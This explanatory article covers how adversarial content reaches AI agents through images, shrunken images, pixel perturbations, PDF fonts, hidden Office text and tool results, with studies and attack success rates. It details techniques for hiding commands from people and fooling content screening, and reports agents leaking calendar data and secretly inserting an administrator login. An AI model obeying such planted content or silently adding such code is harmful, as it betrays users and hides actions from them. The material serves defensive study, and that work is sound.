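# How adversarial content reaches AI systems at work through images, tables, metadata and tools

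## Why does an AI system become easier to attack when it reads more formats and uses tools?

Adversarial content is text, imagery or data prepared to make an AI system that reads it work against the person using the system. This computer security problem has become more important as companies have connected language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next, to office material such as email, contracts, scanned forms and spreadsheets. Many of these systems are multimodal models, meaning they take images or other media as input as well as text. Many are also agents, which are models run in a loop to choose actions, carry them out through tools and read the results. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as searching files, sending an email or making a payment.

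Each format a system accepts gives outsiders another channel, or route for their content to reach the model, and office staff never look at some of these channels. Each tool adds to what a misled model can do. The attack surface is the set of channels that someone other than the user or the operator (the organisation running the system) can influence.

In an invented example, a company's accounts-payable clerk works with an agent that can look up suppliers in the company's register, edit their bank details, schedule payments and send email. A supplier emails a PDF invoice containing a scanned stamp, a table of line items and document properties (fields such as title, author and creation date, stored apart from the pages). When the clerk asks the agent to process the invoice, nearly everything it needs is untrusted content, meaning content whose author is neither the user nor the operator.

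### The context and its missing boundary

The context is everything the model receives at one step: the operator's instructions, the clerk's request, the invoice and whatever the tools have returned so far. Software breaks it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the result as one continuous stream, in which tags mark each passage as coming from the operator, the user, a tool or the model itself. The tags imply that operator instructions outrank the user's messages and that the model should treat tool output as information, not as commands. Developers train models to follow this ranking, but no separate mechanism enforces it.

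Older software had a similar problem, which engineers largely solved. In an SQL injection attack, an outsider types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and pass the outsider's text separately, so the database can't interpret that text as a command. David C argued that language models allow no equivalent remedy in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, and both instructions and data are tokens. He concluded that developers may never be able to eliminate the vulnerability completely and should plan for the remaining risk.

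Measurements by Ye and colleagues support this argument about how models work. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of several models, using identical passages inside different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. Then they put text written in a user's style inside a tool tag. For one model, the classifier gave a 99.7% probability that the text came from a user when the tag was correct, and 87.6% when the tag marked it as tool output. The tag had some effect, but the writing style had a much larger one. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion between tool and user text was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This correlation could have other explanations, but in a related test, when they reworded planted text to remove the imitated style and keep the meaning, the success rate fell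 from 61% to 10%.

How well a model separates instructions from data therefore has to be estimated for each model. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed a formal definition of this separation for models that answer a single prompt, and an approximate measure that needs only the model's outputs.

### How pictures and files enter the context

A language model represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. To add a picture, software first cuts the image into small squares called patches. A visual encoder, which is a neural network trained on images, converts each patch to a vector and then adjusts each vector based on the others. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to the field, calls the resulting vectors visual tokens. The system must then convert them to the same size as word vectors so that both can go in the same sequence. LLaVA, an early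 multimodal model described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), did this by multiplying the image features by a single matrix.

The numbers for Google's Gemma 3, which *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out, show the scale. An image of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 4,096 patches, each 14 pixels square. Averaging neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 visual tokens, which the software places in the prompt. Commercial services use larger patches. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, each patch measures 28 by 28 pixels and counts as one token, so the cost of an image is

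⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A stamp of 200 by 200 pixels, sent alone, takes 8 × 8 = 64 tokens. An A4 page scanned at 150 dots per inch takes 45 × 63 = 2,835 on the models that accept that resolution. Both Anthropic and OpenAI, whose recent models use patches of 32 by 32 pixels, may shrink a large image first, so the model does not always receive the pixels that the clerk has on screen.

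Words in a scanned stamp and words in the clerk's request become vectors in the same sequence, and the same network processes both. A company that checks only typed text for planted commands will therefore miss any that are in the picture.

Both companies state that their models do not receive image metadata, such as the camera model or a caption stored in the file. It reaches the model only if the surrounding application extracts it and adds it as text. The same caution applies to the document properties of a PDF, which reach the model in the invoice example because the company's own software copies them into the context to help spot duplicate invoices.

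Before a model sees a file, software called a parser extracts the file's text and structure. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the system turns each page of a PDF into an image, extracts the page's text, typically 1,500 to 3,000 tokens, and gives both to the model. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same process for PDFs, but from Word and PowerPoint files the service extracts only text and drops embedded pictures and charts. From spreadsheets, it takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds header information and a model-written summary.

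An invoice sent as a PDF reaches the model both as an image of the page and as extracted text, and the two may not match. If the supplier sent the same invoice as a Word file, OpenAI's service would drop any stamp on it, so the agent could not check for one even if a clerk relied on it to do so.

### The agent loop

A chatbot that misreads an invoice gives a wrong answer, which the clerk may notice, whereas an agent goes on to act on the mistake. At each step, the model receives the context and produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a search for a supplier by name. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the context for the model's next step. To process the invoice, the agent might look up the supplier, compare the bank details on file with those on the page, schedule the payment and email a confirmation.

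This loop widens the attack surface as it runs, because every tool result is new text that somebody wrote. If suppliers can submit their own contact details to the register, a lookup brings their words into the context even when the invoice is clean. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents take irreversible actions, that errors compound over successive tool calls, and that an action changes the environment on which the next decision depends. According to David C, the damage can be at most what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. For the invoice agent, that includes redirecting a supplier's payments.

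The channels in the example differ in who controls them and in how much of them the clerk can check by eye.

| Channel | Who can write to it | What the clerk can see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's instructions | The company or the agent's vendor | Usually nothing |
| Clerk's request | The clerk | All of it |
| Covering email | Anyone who can write to the accounts address | The message as the mail program displays it |
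| Page images, including the stamp | The supplier, or anyone who altered the file on its way | The page and the stamp, but not small changes to pixels |
| Text from the parser | The supplier, or anyone who altered the file on its way | Only what also appears on the page |
| Line-item table | The supplier, or anyone who altered the file on its way | The printed cells, but not the rows and columns as the parser delivers them |
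| Document properties | The supplier, and the program that made the file | Nothing, unless the clerk opens the properties panel |
| Supplier records and other tool results | Colleagues, and suppliers who submit their own details | Nothing, unless the clerk opens the record |

When an outside firm provides a tool, adversarial content can also reach the model through the tool's description, the text that explains what the tool does and how to call it.

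### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022, means getting a model to follow commands that the people in charge of it did not give. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types commands intended to override the operator's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker does not interact with the system but plants commands in content the model will read, so that it acts for the attacker instead of the user.

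Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full statement of indirect prompt injection. Most earlier discussion had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. They argued that an application which retrieves outside material blurs the line between data and instructions, and they compared processing such material to running a stranger's program. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications built on the model GPT-4. In one demonstration, Bing Chat read the web page open beside it in the browser, and text invisible to human visitors changed its behaviour. The demonstrations showed that the attack was possible but did not establish how often it would succeed.

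Greshake and colleagues also classified the ways attackers deliver commands. An attacker can leave commands on a web page or in a code repository and wait for a system to retrieve them. A more active method is to email them to an assistant that processes incoming mail. Attackers can also hide commands in images, or use a short command that tells the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Finally, they can trick users into pasting planted text into their own requests. This last method qualifies the table above, because the clerk's request is free of outside influence only if the clerk writes all of it.

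### Planted commands and false content

A supplier, or a criminal posing as one, can also send an invoice with the wrong bank account number, or with a quantity altered so that the agent approves too large a sum. This is a false-content attack, which uses false information without any command to lead the model to a wrong result. Clerks have long faced this kind of fraud on paper, but with an AI system the attacker can also show the model a number that the clerk does not see.

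Adversarial content counts as an injection if it contains a command, whatever harm follows. Greshake and colleagues, for example, describe planted commands that make a model summarise a document wrongly, so the injection leaves the user with false information. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) makes a similar distinction based on the attacker's objective, separating attacks on the correctness of a model's output from attacks that take control of its behaviour. Of the 65 studies whose experiments it tabulates, 20 concern correctness and 14 concern control, while most of the rest concern bypassing safety rules or corrupting training data. Images or video feature in 58 of the 65.

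Planted commands and false data call for different defences. A filter that looks for commands will pass an invoice with a false account number, because the invoice contains no command. Comparing the account number with one that the supplier confirmed by telephone catches the false number, but it does not stop a planted command to email the supplier list to a stranger. An attacker can also combine the two by putting a false number on the invoice along with a command to skip the comparison.

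### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under a stated definition of success. For the invoice agent, the same trials could give three different rates, depending on whether success means that the agent calls the tool that edits bank details, that it schedules a payment to the wrong account, or that money leaves the company after a clerk approves the payment.

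Ye and colleagues tested six models as agents that had to summarise a web page containing planted text, on a computer that also held a file of secrets. They counted an attack as successful when the agent uploaded that file to a remote server. Ordinary planted commands succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts against five of the models and in 26% against the sixth. When the researchers changed only the planted text, the rates rose to between 56% and 70%. A low rate therefore applies only to the model and attack tested, and a more skilful attacker may do far better.

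Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success, even when each one rarely works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 2% per attempt, an attacker who sends fifty invoices has about a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a text that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker can vary the text.

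Comparisons between published rates need similar care. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models alike. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). Besides indirect injection, the four benchmarks covered harmful requests from users and models breaking rules to reach their goals, so part of the disagreement probably reflects differences in what they test.

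## How can an image carry an attack?

Attackers can put text in a picture for the model to read, or arrange the pixels so that text appears only when software shrinks the picture. They can also make small computed changes to the pixels, called perturbations, that alter what the model perceives without adding text. Researchers have used text in images to give commands to commercial models. They have also used perturbations to make commercial models describe scenes that aren't there, a false-content attack. There is much less evidence that perturbations can also give commands to closed models, whose developers keep the internal parameters private.

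### Text drawn in the picture

Multimodal models can read text in pictures, which is why companies use them for scanned invoices and forms. An attacker can therefore write commands in an image, and a filter that checks only typed text will miss them. The attacker doesn't need to hide the words if no person will look at the picture, which is often the case when an agent opens the image files in a software project or works from screenshots of web pages.

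If a person might see the image, the attacker can make the words very faint. A greyscale pixel is a number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Letters with a value of 250 on a background of 255 are almost invisible on a screen, but the encoder works from the numbers, which still differ. Letters set to exactly 255 would disappear for the model too, because the encoder receives only pixels.

In July 2026 DeepKeep, a company that sells security for AI systems, announced a weakness of this kind called InkJect. According to the trade news site IT-Online, the attacker places an image containing commands in a public repository, where developers share code and files. When a developer asks a model to build a feature using that repository, the model opens the image. In one test, the developer asked for a basic information page for a website. The model also added a member login with administrator credentials,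 which gave the attacker full access, and did not mention it. DeepKeep used both near-invisible and slanted lettering. Scanners based on optical character recognition, software that converts pictures of text into characters, missed the slanted text, but the models could still read it.

DeepKeep named GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as susceptible and reported the problem to OpenAI and Anthropic. Yossi Altevet, its chief technology officer, claimed that models that would flag and refuse a command in text could be manipulated by the same command in an image. These claims come from a vendor whose products address the problem. IT-Online reports that success rates varied between models but gives neither the rates nor the number of trials. DeepKeep's description of InkJect as a new class of vulnerability is also doubtful, because in 2023 Greshake and colleagues had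 already listed images among the places to hide commands. The demonstrations are still plausible, because they rely only on the models' ordinary ability to read, and a scanner that reads less well than the model it protects will miss some text.

### Text that appears when software shrinks the image

Many services shrink large images by downsampling, which replaces each group of pixels with a single pixel. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour sampling, keeps one pixel from each group, so an attacker who knows which pixels the method will keep can write a message using only those pixels.

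Suppose the software reduces a grey image to a quarter of its width and height, so that each block of 4 × 4 pixels becomes one pixel. The attacker leaves fifteen pixels of a block at 200, a light grey, and sets the one that the software will keep to 40, which is nearly black. Someone looking at the full-size image sees roughly the average of the block:

(15 × 200 + 40) / 16 = 190

At full size, the block looks barely darker than the blocks around it, which have a value of 200. When the image is shrunk, the block becomes a single pixel with a value of 40, which stands out sharply. By altering many blocks this way, the attacker can draw dark letters that are legible only in the small image.

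Other downsampling methods make the attack harder. Software that averages all sixteen pixels would produce 190 and leave the letters almost invisible. The common bilinear and bicubic methods typically compute each new pixel as a weighted average of the 4 or 16 pixels nearest to one point, so an attacker has to adjust several pixels in proportion to their weights. The result also depends on the exact method and final size, so letters hidden in an image prepared for one service may not appear on another.

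The security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on working products in August 2025, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. The targets included Google Assistant and several versions of Google's Gemini, among them a command-line agent. In one demonstration, a user gave this agent an image that looked harmless at full size but revealed a command when shrunk. The agent then emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to an outside address, which it could do because its configuration approved tool calls without asking the user.

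Trail of Bits showed that commercial systems would follow commands that the person supplying the picture could not see, though it chose its targets and did not measure a success rate. The attacker needs to know how the software shrinks images before they reach the model, but doesn't need to know anything about the model itself, because the shrunken image contains ordinary legible text. The firm advised developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them or, where shrinking is unavoidable, to show users the image exactly as the model will receive it.

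### How attackers compute a perturbation

A perturbation contains no legible text at any size. The attacker starts with a source image, which people will see, and a target image, which the model should perceive instead. Because a visual encoder gives similar vectors to images with similar content, the attacker looks for pixel changes that turn the vector of the source towards that of the target. If x is the source image, t the target, f the encoder and δ the list of changes, the attacker's objective is to

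maximise cos( f(x + δ), f(t) ) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The limit ε caps the change to each colour value. Researchers commonly set it to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 200 can become any value from 184 to 216.

The attacker's software finds the changes by computing a gradient, which shows how to adjust every colour value so that the cosine rises fastest. It moves the values slightly in that direction, cuts any change larger than ε back to ε, and repeats the process, typically 300 times. Each change is small, but even an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and the effects of changing them add up.

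Computing a gradient requires the encoder's internal parameters, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their commercial models. Attackers therefore compute the perturbation on surrogates, models that anyone can download, and then send the finished image to the closed model. Researchers say an attack transfers when it is built on one model and succeeds against another that the attacker could not inspect. The usual surrogates are versions of CLIP, an open model that matches images with captions.

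### The evidence on transfer

The first experiments on putting commands in perturbations used open models. In *(Ab)using Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), Bagdasaryan and colleagues altered images and sound recordings so that LLaVA and PandaGPT produced text the attacker chose or followed a planted command later in the conversation. In *Image Hijacks* (2023), Bailey and colleagues made LLaVA produce chosen text, leak its context and ignore its safety training, with success rates above 80%. Both groups adjusted the pixels to make a particular response more probable. This objective differs from matching a target image and requires gradients from the whole model, including the part that produces text.

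*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) then tested whether jailbreak images of this kind, which make a model break its safety rules, also work on models that were not used to make them. The researchers computed images on one open model or on several together, and the images worked on those models but almost never on others. The exceptions were models that closely resembled the ones attacked, such as versions of the same model at different stages of training.

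Attacks that only change what a model perceives transfer much better. M-Attack, published in 2025, optimizes the encoder objective on several CLIP surrogates at once. Each step matches a random crop of the source to a random crop of the target, which concentrates the changes on meaningful details. It succeeded in more than 90% of attempts against models such as GPT-4o.

Some of the same researchers later found a weakness in the method. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients from successive crops and found them almost unrelated, even where the crops overlapped heavily. The encoder cuts each crop into patches on a fixed grid, so a slight shift changes which pixels fall into the same patch. The researchers' improved version, M-Attack-V2, steadies the direction of change by averaging the gradients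 of ten crops at each step and adding images similar to the target.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) presented O-Attack. Earlier methods mostly compared images at the last layer, or stage of computation, of each surrogate. But when the researchers compared CLIP models with two open multimodal models, some slightly earlier layers resembled those of the other models more closely than the last layer did. O-Attack therefore uses several late layers. It also pulls the image towards captions of the target and away from captions of the source, and it randomly switches off parts of the surrogates so that the perturbation can't depend on any one part.

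O-Attack also favours perturbations that work evenly across surrogates. If μ is the average similarity to the target over all surrogates and crops, and σ² is the variance, the attack maximises

μ − λσ²

where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Three surrogates with similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have the same average as three at 0.7, but the even set scores higher. The number of surrogates matters as well: average success on six commercial models was 81.4% with three and 60.0% with only one. An image takes about four minutes to compute on a single high-end consumer graphics card.

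### What O-Attack achieved

With a pixel limit of 16, O-Attack succeeded in an average of 77.1% of attempts against ten commercial models. M-Attack reached 36.2% with the same surrogates, and M-Attack-V2 reached 65.5% with one additional surrogate. O-Attack's success rate ranged from 62.3% on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on xAI's Grok, and was 77.2% on GPT-5.4. Nie and colleagues describe all ten as frontier models, but some are lighter versions, such as the preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

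Success in these figures means that the model described the wrong scene. The researchers had each model describe both the altered image and the target. A second language model, which they do not name, scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.5 counted as a success. The researchers told the scoring model to ignore fine details and to give between 0.5 and 0.7 when the subject was the same but details were missing. In one example, the models looked at an altered picture of a butterfly and described a person in bed with cats. In another, the source showed a toy fire engine and the target showed geese on water, and several models mixed the two images, describing geese next to a colourful dock or boat.

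An image can do harm without carrying a command if it makes a model describe it wrongly. Nie and colleagues asked models to decide whether images contained violence, sexual content, illegal activity or shocking material. The perturbation cut the share of unsafe images that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. It also lowered the average accuracy of six models on ordinary questions about photographs from 60.7% to 16.1%.

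More reasoning did not consistently make GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 more resistant to O-Attack. The attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 was 64% when the model answered directly and 70% when it reasoned at high effort. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes noticed that part of the image looked suspicious and zoomed in, but its final answer still matched the target. They point out that the perturbation has already altered the visual features the model receives, and reasoning in text does not directly change those features.

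Zhao and colleagues also tested newer models than those in the O-Attack study. M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 60% of attempts on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The same attack had succeeded in 100% of attempts on GPT-5 and 67% on Claude 3.7. The newer OpenAI models therefore appear more resistant than GPT-5, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 appears less resistant than Claude 3.7, although a different model judged the older results.

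### How visible and how reliable are these attacks?

The pixel limit has a large effect on success. The table shows O-Attack's average on six commercial models and M-Attack-V2's results on GPT-6 Astra. For the last column, Zhao and colleagues showed people a mix of clean images and images altered by M-Attack-V2 and asked them to label each one.

| Largest change to a colour value, out of 255 | O-Attack, six models | M-Attack-V2, GPT-6 Astra | Altered images that people identified |
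|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | – | 13% | – |
| 8 | 47.7% | 44% | 27.4% |
| 12 | 67.3% | – | – |
| 16 | 81.4% | 68% | 42% |

At the limit of 16, which most published rates use, people who knew that some images were altered still missed more than half of the altered ones. Someone opening an attachment at work would probably miss more. A limit of 4 greatly weakens the attack on GPT-6 Astra, but M-Attack-V2 still succeeded in 57% of attempts against Grok 4.7. A perturbation can also survive ordinary file handling. When Zhao and colleagues recompressed their images as JPEG files, success fell only from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o and from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5. Stronger filtering removed most of the effect.

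The two attack columns do not show which method is better, because Zhao and colleagues counted a similarity score of 0.3 or more as a success, while the threshold for O-Attack was 0.5. Their figures for GPT-6 Astra at the limit of 16 also vary: 60% in the main test, 68% in the comparison of pixel limits and 53% on a larger set of 1,000 image pairs.

Rates from different research groups vary even more. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports a 9% success rate for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nie and colleagues measured 42.8% for the same attack on the same model, with the same pixel limit and a stricter standard of success. The two groups used different images and surrogates, and either difference could explain part of the gap. Each group was also comparing M-Attack with a new method of its own, so neither was neutral.

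Different groups using different methods have found that perturbations transfer. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy covered parts of each source image and asked an open model what it saw, to find the regions its answer depended on. They then concentrated the perturbation in those regions. They did not query the closed models while building the attack, but it reached success rates of 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. People who checked 300 of the automatic judgements agreed with 93.7% of them, so the high rates are unlikely to be merely an error of the judging model, at least under the study's fairly loose standard.

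These experiments mostly make a model describe one everyday photograph as if it were another. Zhao and colleagues also started from chest X-rays and succeeded in 97% of attempts on GPT-4o, but the targets were the same everyday pictures. A doctor would quickly notice if a model described an X-ray as a street scene. An attacker would gain more from changing one digit of an account number or the apparent size of a tumour, but success at replacing whole scenes is weak evidence that such small changes are possible.

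### Can a perturbation give commands to a closed model?

A command contains much more information than the general subject of a picture. To make an agent send a file to a particular address, for example, the perturbation must convey the action, the file and the address. The three 2026 studies measured success by what the models described or answered, not by whether an agent carried out a planted command.

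Their results on detail suggest that this would be difficult with current methods. Zhao and colleagues gave each target a few keywords and counted how many appeared in the model's description. On GPT-6 Astra, at least a quarter of the keywords appeared in 69% of cases, but all of them in only 20%. When Nie and colleagues raised the similarity score required to count as a success, O-Attack's success rate fell close to zero on many models at the strictest settings. The perturbations conveyed the subject of a scene far more reliably than its details. This evidence is indirect because neither group was trying to transmit words. A method designed to do so might work better.

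The most direct evidence still comes from work on open models. Bagdasaryan, Bailey and their colleagues showed that perturbations can carry commands when the attacker has full access to the model. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jailbreaks made in a similar way hardly transfer to other models. A likely reason for the contrast with O-Attack is that different encoders represent a picture's content in similar ways, while a command must also produce a specific response from the language model behind the encoder, and language models may differ more.

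The evidence against perturbations that carry commands is therefore moderate at best. It consists of one large negative study of open models from 2024 and the loss of detail in the 2026 results, and neither rules out a better attack. New methods such as M-Attack-V2 and O-Attack have already quickly raised transfer rates on the easier task. For an organisation using a closed model, the better-demonstrated danger is commands written as text in an image, including text that becomes legible only after the image is shrunk. Perturbations matter most where a decision depends directly on what the model detects in an image, as in screening for unsafe content.

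## How can a document show a person one thing and a model another?

People read a document as it appears on screen or paper. A model usually receives text that a parser has extracted from the file, sometimes with an image of the page. The parser and the viewer that draws the page rely on different information in the file, so an attacker can make the extracted text differ from what a person sees.

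### From drawing commands to text

A PDF page consists mainly of drawing commands. To show "Total: 900" on an invoice, the commands select a font and size, move to a position on the page and list a code for each character. The PDF viewer looks up each code in the font and draws the matching character shape, called a glyph.

A parser uses the same codes but not the shapes. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes how it recovers the characters. It first checks for a table called the ToUnicode map, which matches each code to a character. If the file has no such table, the parser infers the characters from the names of the glyphs. If the glyphs have no names either, it treats the codes themselves as characters. Parsers handle incomplete information differently, so two of them can extract different text from the same page.

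A PDF can also attach replacement text to a passage, in a field called ActualText, to help with copying and accessibility. The viewer uses neither this field nor the ToUnicode map when it draws the page, so an attacker can change either one without changing how the page looks. The PDF standard does not require the extracted text to match the drawn page.

### Text that nobody sees

Many parsers extract a document's text but ignore the commands that control its appearance, so the simplest attack is white text on a white page. People have used this in résumés and academic manuscripts. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists other ways to hide text, such as making it tiny or fully transparent, covering it with an image, placing it beyond the edge of the page or restricting drawing to an area of zero size. PDFs also allow hidden layers and a text mode that draws nothing. Software that makes scanned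 pages searchable uses this mode to add the recognised words to the scan, so its presence alone doesn't indicate an attack.

Liu and Ming tried these methods on ten programs that can draw PDF pages and extract their text. All ten extracted text of near-zero size, and nine extracted text set in the mode that paints nothing. Six extracted text from a hidden layer, but only three extracted text placed off the page. A company can't assume that one parser reads the same text as another system. Murray found that ChatGPT could read off-page text that the common parser pdftotext had left out.

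### Different text behind visible words

An altered font can make a parser extract different text from what a person sees, even when every character on the page is visible. *PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this before companies used language models to read documents. It targeted plagiarism detectors, search engines and systems that assign reviewers to conference papers. According to the paper, these services avoided optical character recognition (OCR) because of the computing it required. They therefore never compared the extracted text with the shapes on the page.

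Suppose the drawing commands on an invoice contain the code for 9. An attacker can change the ToUnicode map so that the parser returns 4 while the viewer still draws a 9. Or the attacker can change the font's glyph for that code, so that the viewer draws a 4 while the parser still returns 9. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, changed glyphs to hide commands from readers in PDFs and web pages. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) describes a similar font that can make a command planted in a manuscript appear as a copyright notice.

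Xiong and colleagues found that commands to include a company slogan in the answer succeeded in 70% of attempts with PDFs and 47% with web pages. They also connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a Gmail account and planted commands to email personal data from the user's conversation to an attacker. Plain commands leaked names in 50% of tests but never leaked US Social Security numbers. When they disguised the command as a backup request, the model sent Social Security numbers in 20% of tests. None of 60 antivirus products flagged the fonts.

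Developers have since replaced these models, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but the weakness in parsers remains. In Liu and Ming's tests, an altered ToUnicode map changed the text extracted by seven of the ten programs that both draw and extract text, and by all six text-extraction pipelines.

An attacker can also leave every word visible and unchanged but alter the order in which a parser reads them, which a filter for hidden text would not detect. A parser that follows the order of a page's drawing commands may read down each column where a person would read across, separating prices from their items. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) built a PowerPoint slide from three text boxes that reads "Contractor indemnifies Client". Four of the five PowerPoint parsers tested use ordering rules that would return "Client indemnifies Contractor",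 which gives the obligation to the wrong party.

### Notes, metadata and invisible characters

Word and PowerPoint files are compressed archives that store the main text, headers, notes, comments and properties as separate parts. Li measured what ten widely used parsers extract from Office files by putting a unique marker in each place that can hold text and searching the output for it. In 31 places, at least one parser's output differed from what a person would normally see. In 19 of them the output included text that people would not see, and in the other 12 it left out text that they would.

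PowerPoint parsers mostly erred by including content that people don't see when the slides are shown. One of them, Microsoft's markitdown, returned speaker notes, hidden slides, the names of shapes and alternative text, which describes pictures for people who cannot see them. Word parsers mostly left out visible text. Two common ones, python-docx and unstructured, omitted headers, footers, footnotes and text boxes. Li used an equipment manual to show how such omissions could cause harm. The manual gave the maximum safe pressure only in a footer, and a model that received the text without the footer reported that the manual stated no limit.

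These features are also common in ordinary files, so a filter can't treat them as signs of an attack. In Li's sample of real documents, 71% of presentations had speaker notes, 56% of Word files had footers and 7% of Word files had hidden text.

Some characters have no visible shape. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of 235 control and formatting characters were invisible when tested in a terminal, a text document and a data file, though other software may display some of them. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) shows two ways to write a command with such characters, one of which uses a single invisible character for each letter. These characters survive as distinct tokens, so they can reach the model, but the model must still work out what they spell.

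The software between a document and a model determines whether any of this material reaches the model. For example, the document-search pipeline in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) can remove invisible characters and hidden parts of web pages, but it also extracts the title and description fields from SVG drawings, even though these fields aren't part of the picture.

| Part of the file | Can reach the model through | Does not reach it through |
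|---|---|---|
| Document properties | Applications that copy them into the context, and coding agents that unpack the file | Page images |
| EXIF fields (details a camera stores in a photo) and stored captions | Applications that extract them and add them as text | Image uploads to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models |
| Title and description of an SVG drawing | The pipeline in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* | Page images |
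| Alternative text | markitdown, from PowerPoint files | Page images |
| Replacement text in a PDF | Five of the ten programs that draw and extract | The six text-extraction pipelines |
| Speaker notes | markitdown, from PowerPoint files | Images of the slides |
| Comments | Some spreadsheet parsers, and systems that give the model a web page's source code | Page images, unless the viewer displays comments |
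| Invisible Unicode characters | Parsers that copy characters unchanged | Page images, and pipelines that strip these characters |

PDF annotations, such as sticky notes, are harder to place in the table. A PDF stores them separately from the page's drawing commands, and a page image may show a note's icon but not its text. Liu and Ming's tests did not cover annotations, so a company has to check how its own parser treats them.

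### How assistants responded

Liu and Ming collected 25 ways to make the text extracted from a PDF differ from what its pages show, and tried them on seven commercial services in March 2026. The altered PDFs contained false claims or wrong answers but no commands. The researchers asked each service for an ordinary summary or the answer to a simple question, and counted a method as working if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Between 12 and 21 methods worked on each service. When the researchers removed the alterations and repeated the requests 1,260 times, no service produced a false claim.

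The low standard of one success in ten attempts made little difference. Of the 169 combinations of method and service that met it, counting summaries and questions separately, 161 succeeded in at least eight attempts out of ten.

Results depended more on how the service processed the file than on the model. Three Claude models of different sizes were vulnerable to the same 15 methods, while GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 through OpenAI's API and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. Claude receives both page images and text from PDFs and was still vulnerable, so giving a model both views does not ensure that it compares them.

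In October 2026, Li also tested five Office-file attacks of this kind on four chat assistants and four coding agents. One attack relied on how spreadsheets display numbers. The attacks succeeded in 64% of 400 trials. One Word file contained a claim of security certification in a hidden paragraph. In another, the letters "un" were hidden just before the visible word "authorized", and some systems reported that a transfer was unauthorized.

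The attacks misled Claude's chat assistant in 80% of trials but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in only 24%. Claude Code often unpacked the file and inspected its parts, and could then notice that some text was hidden. Li also repeated four of the attacks by giving the extracted text directly to three models. All three gave the wrong answer every time, but answered correctly when he gave them text from a clean version. He used only a few documents for each attack, but this experiment is good evidence that the errors came from the extracted text and not from the models' reasoning.

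A small experiment in Howard's *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (November 2026) suggests which kinds of hidden text are most likely to influence an assistant. Howard reported giving Claude and OpenAI's Codex an algebra quiz with five visible problems and an optional challenge. A second version looked identical on the page, but its extractable text added a sixth problem, a request to identify the model, a request involving a cryptographic signature and a phrase from *The Shining*. That text also reversed the order of two visible questions.

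Both assistants solved the sixth problem correctly. Neither visibly followed the other hidden requests, and both kept the printed questions in order. Claude noted that the sixth problem was not on the printed page but included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions, yet it also solved the problem.

Howard ran each model once on each version, so the test doesn't measure how often models fail. It does show that an assistant can notice hidden text, ignore the obvious commands in it and still let the text change its work. An extra algebra problem fits naturally into a request for an answer sheet, as an extra line item might into an invoice.

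### Detecting hidden text by comparing the two views

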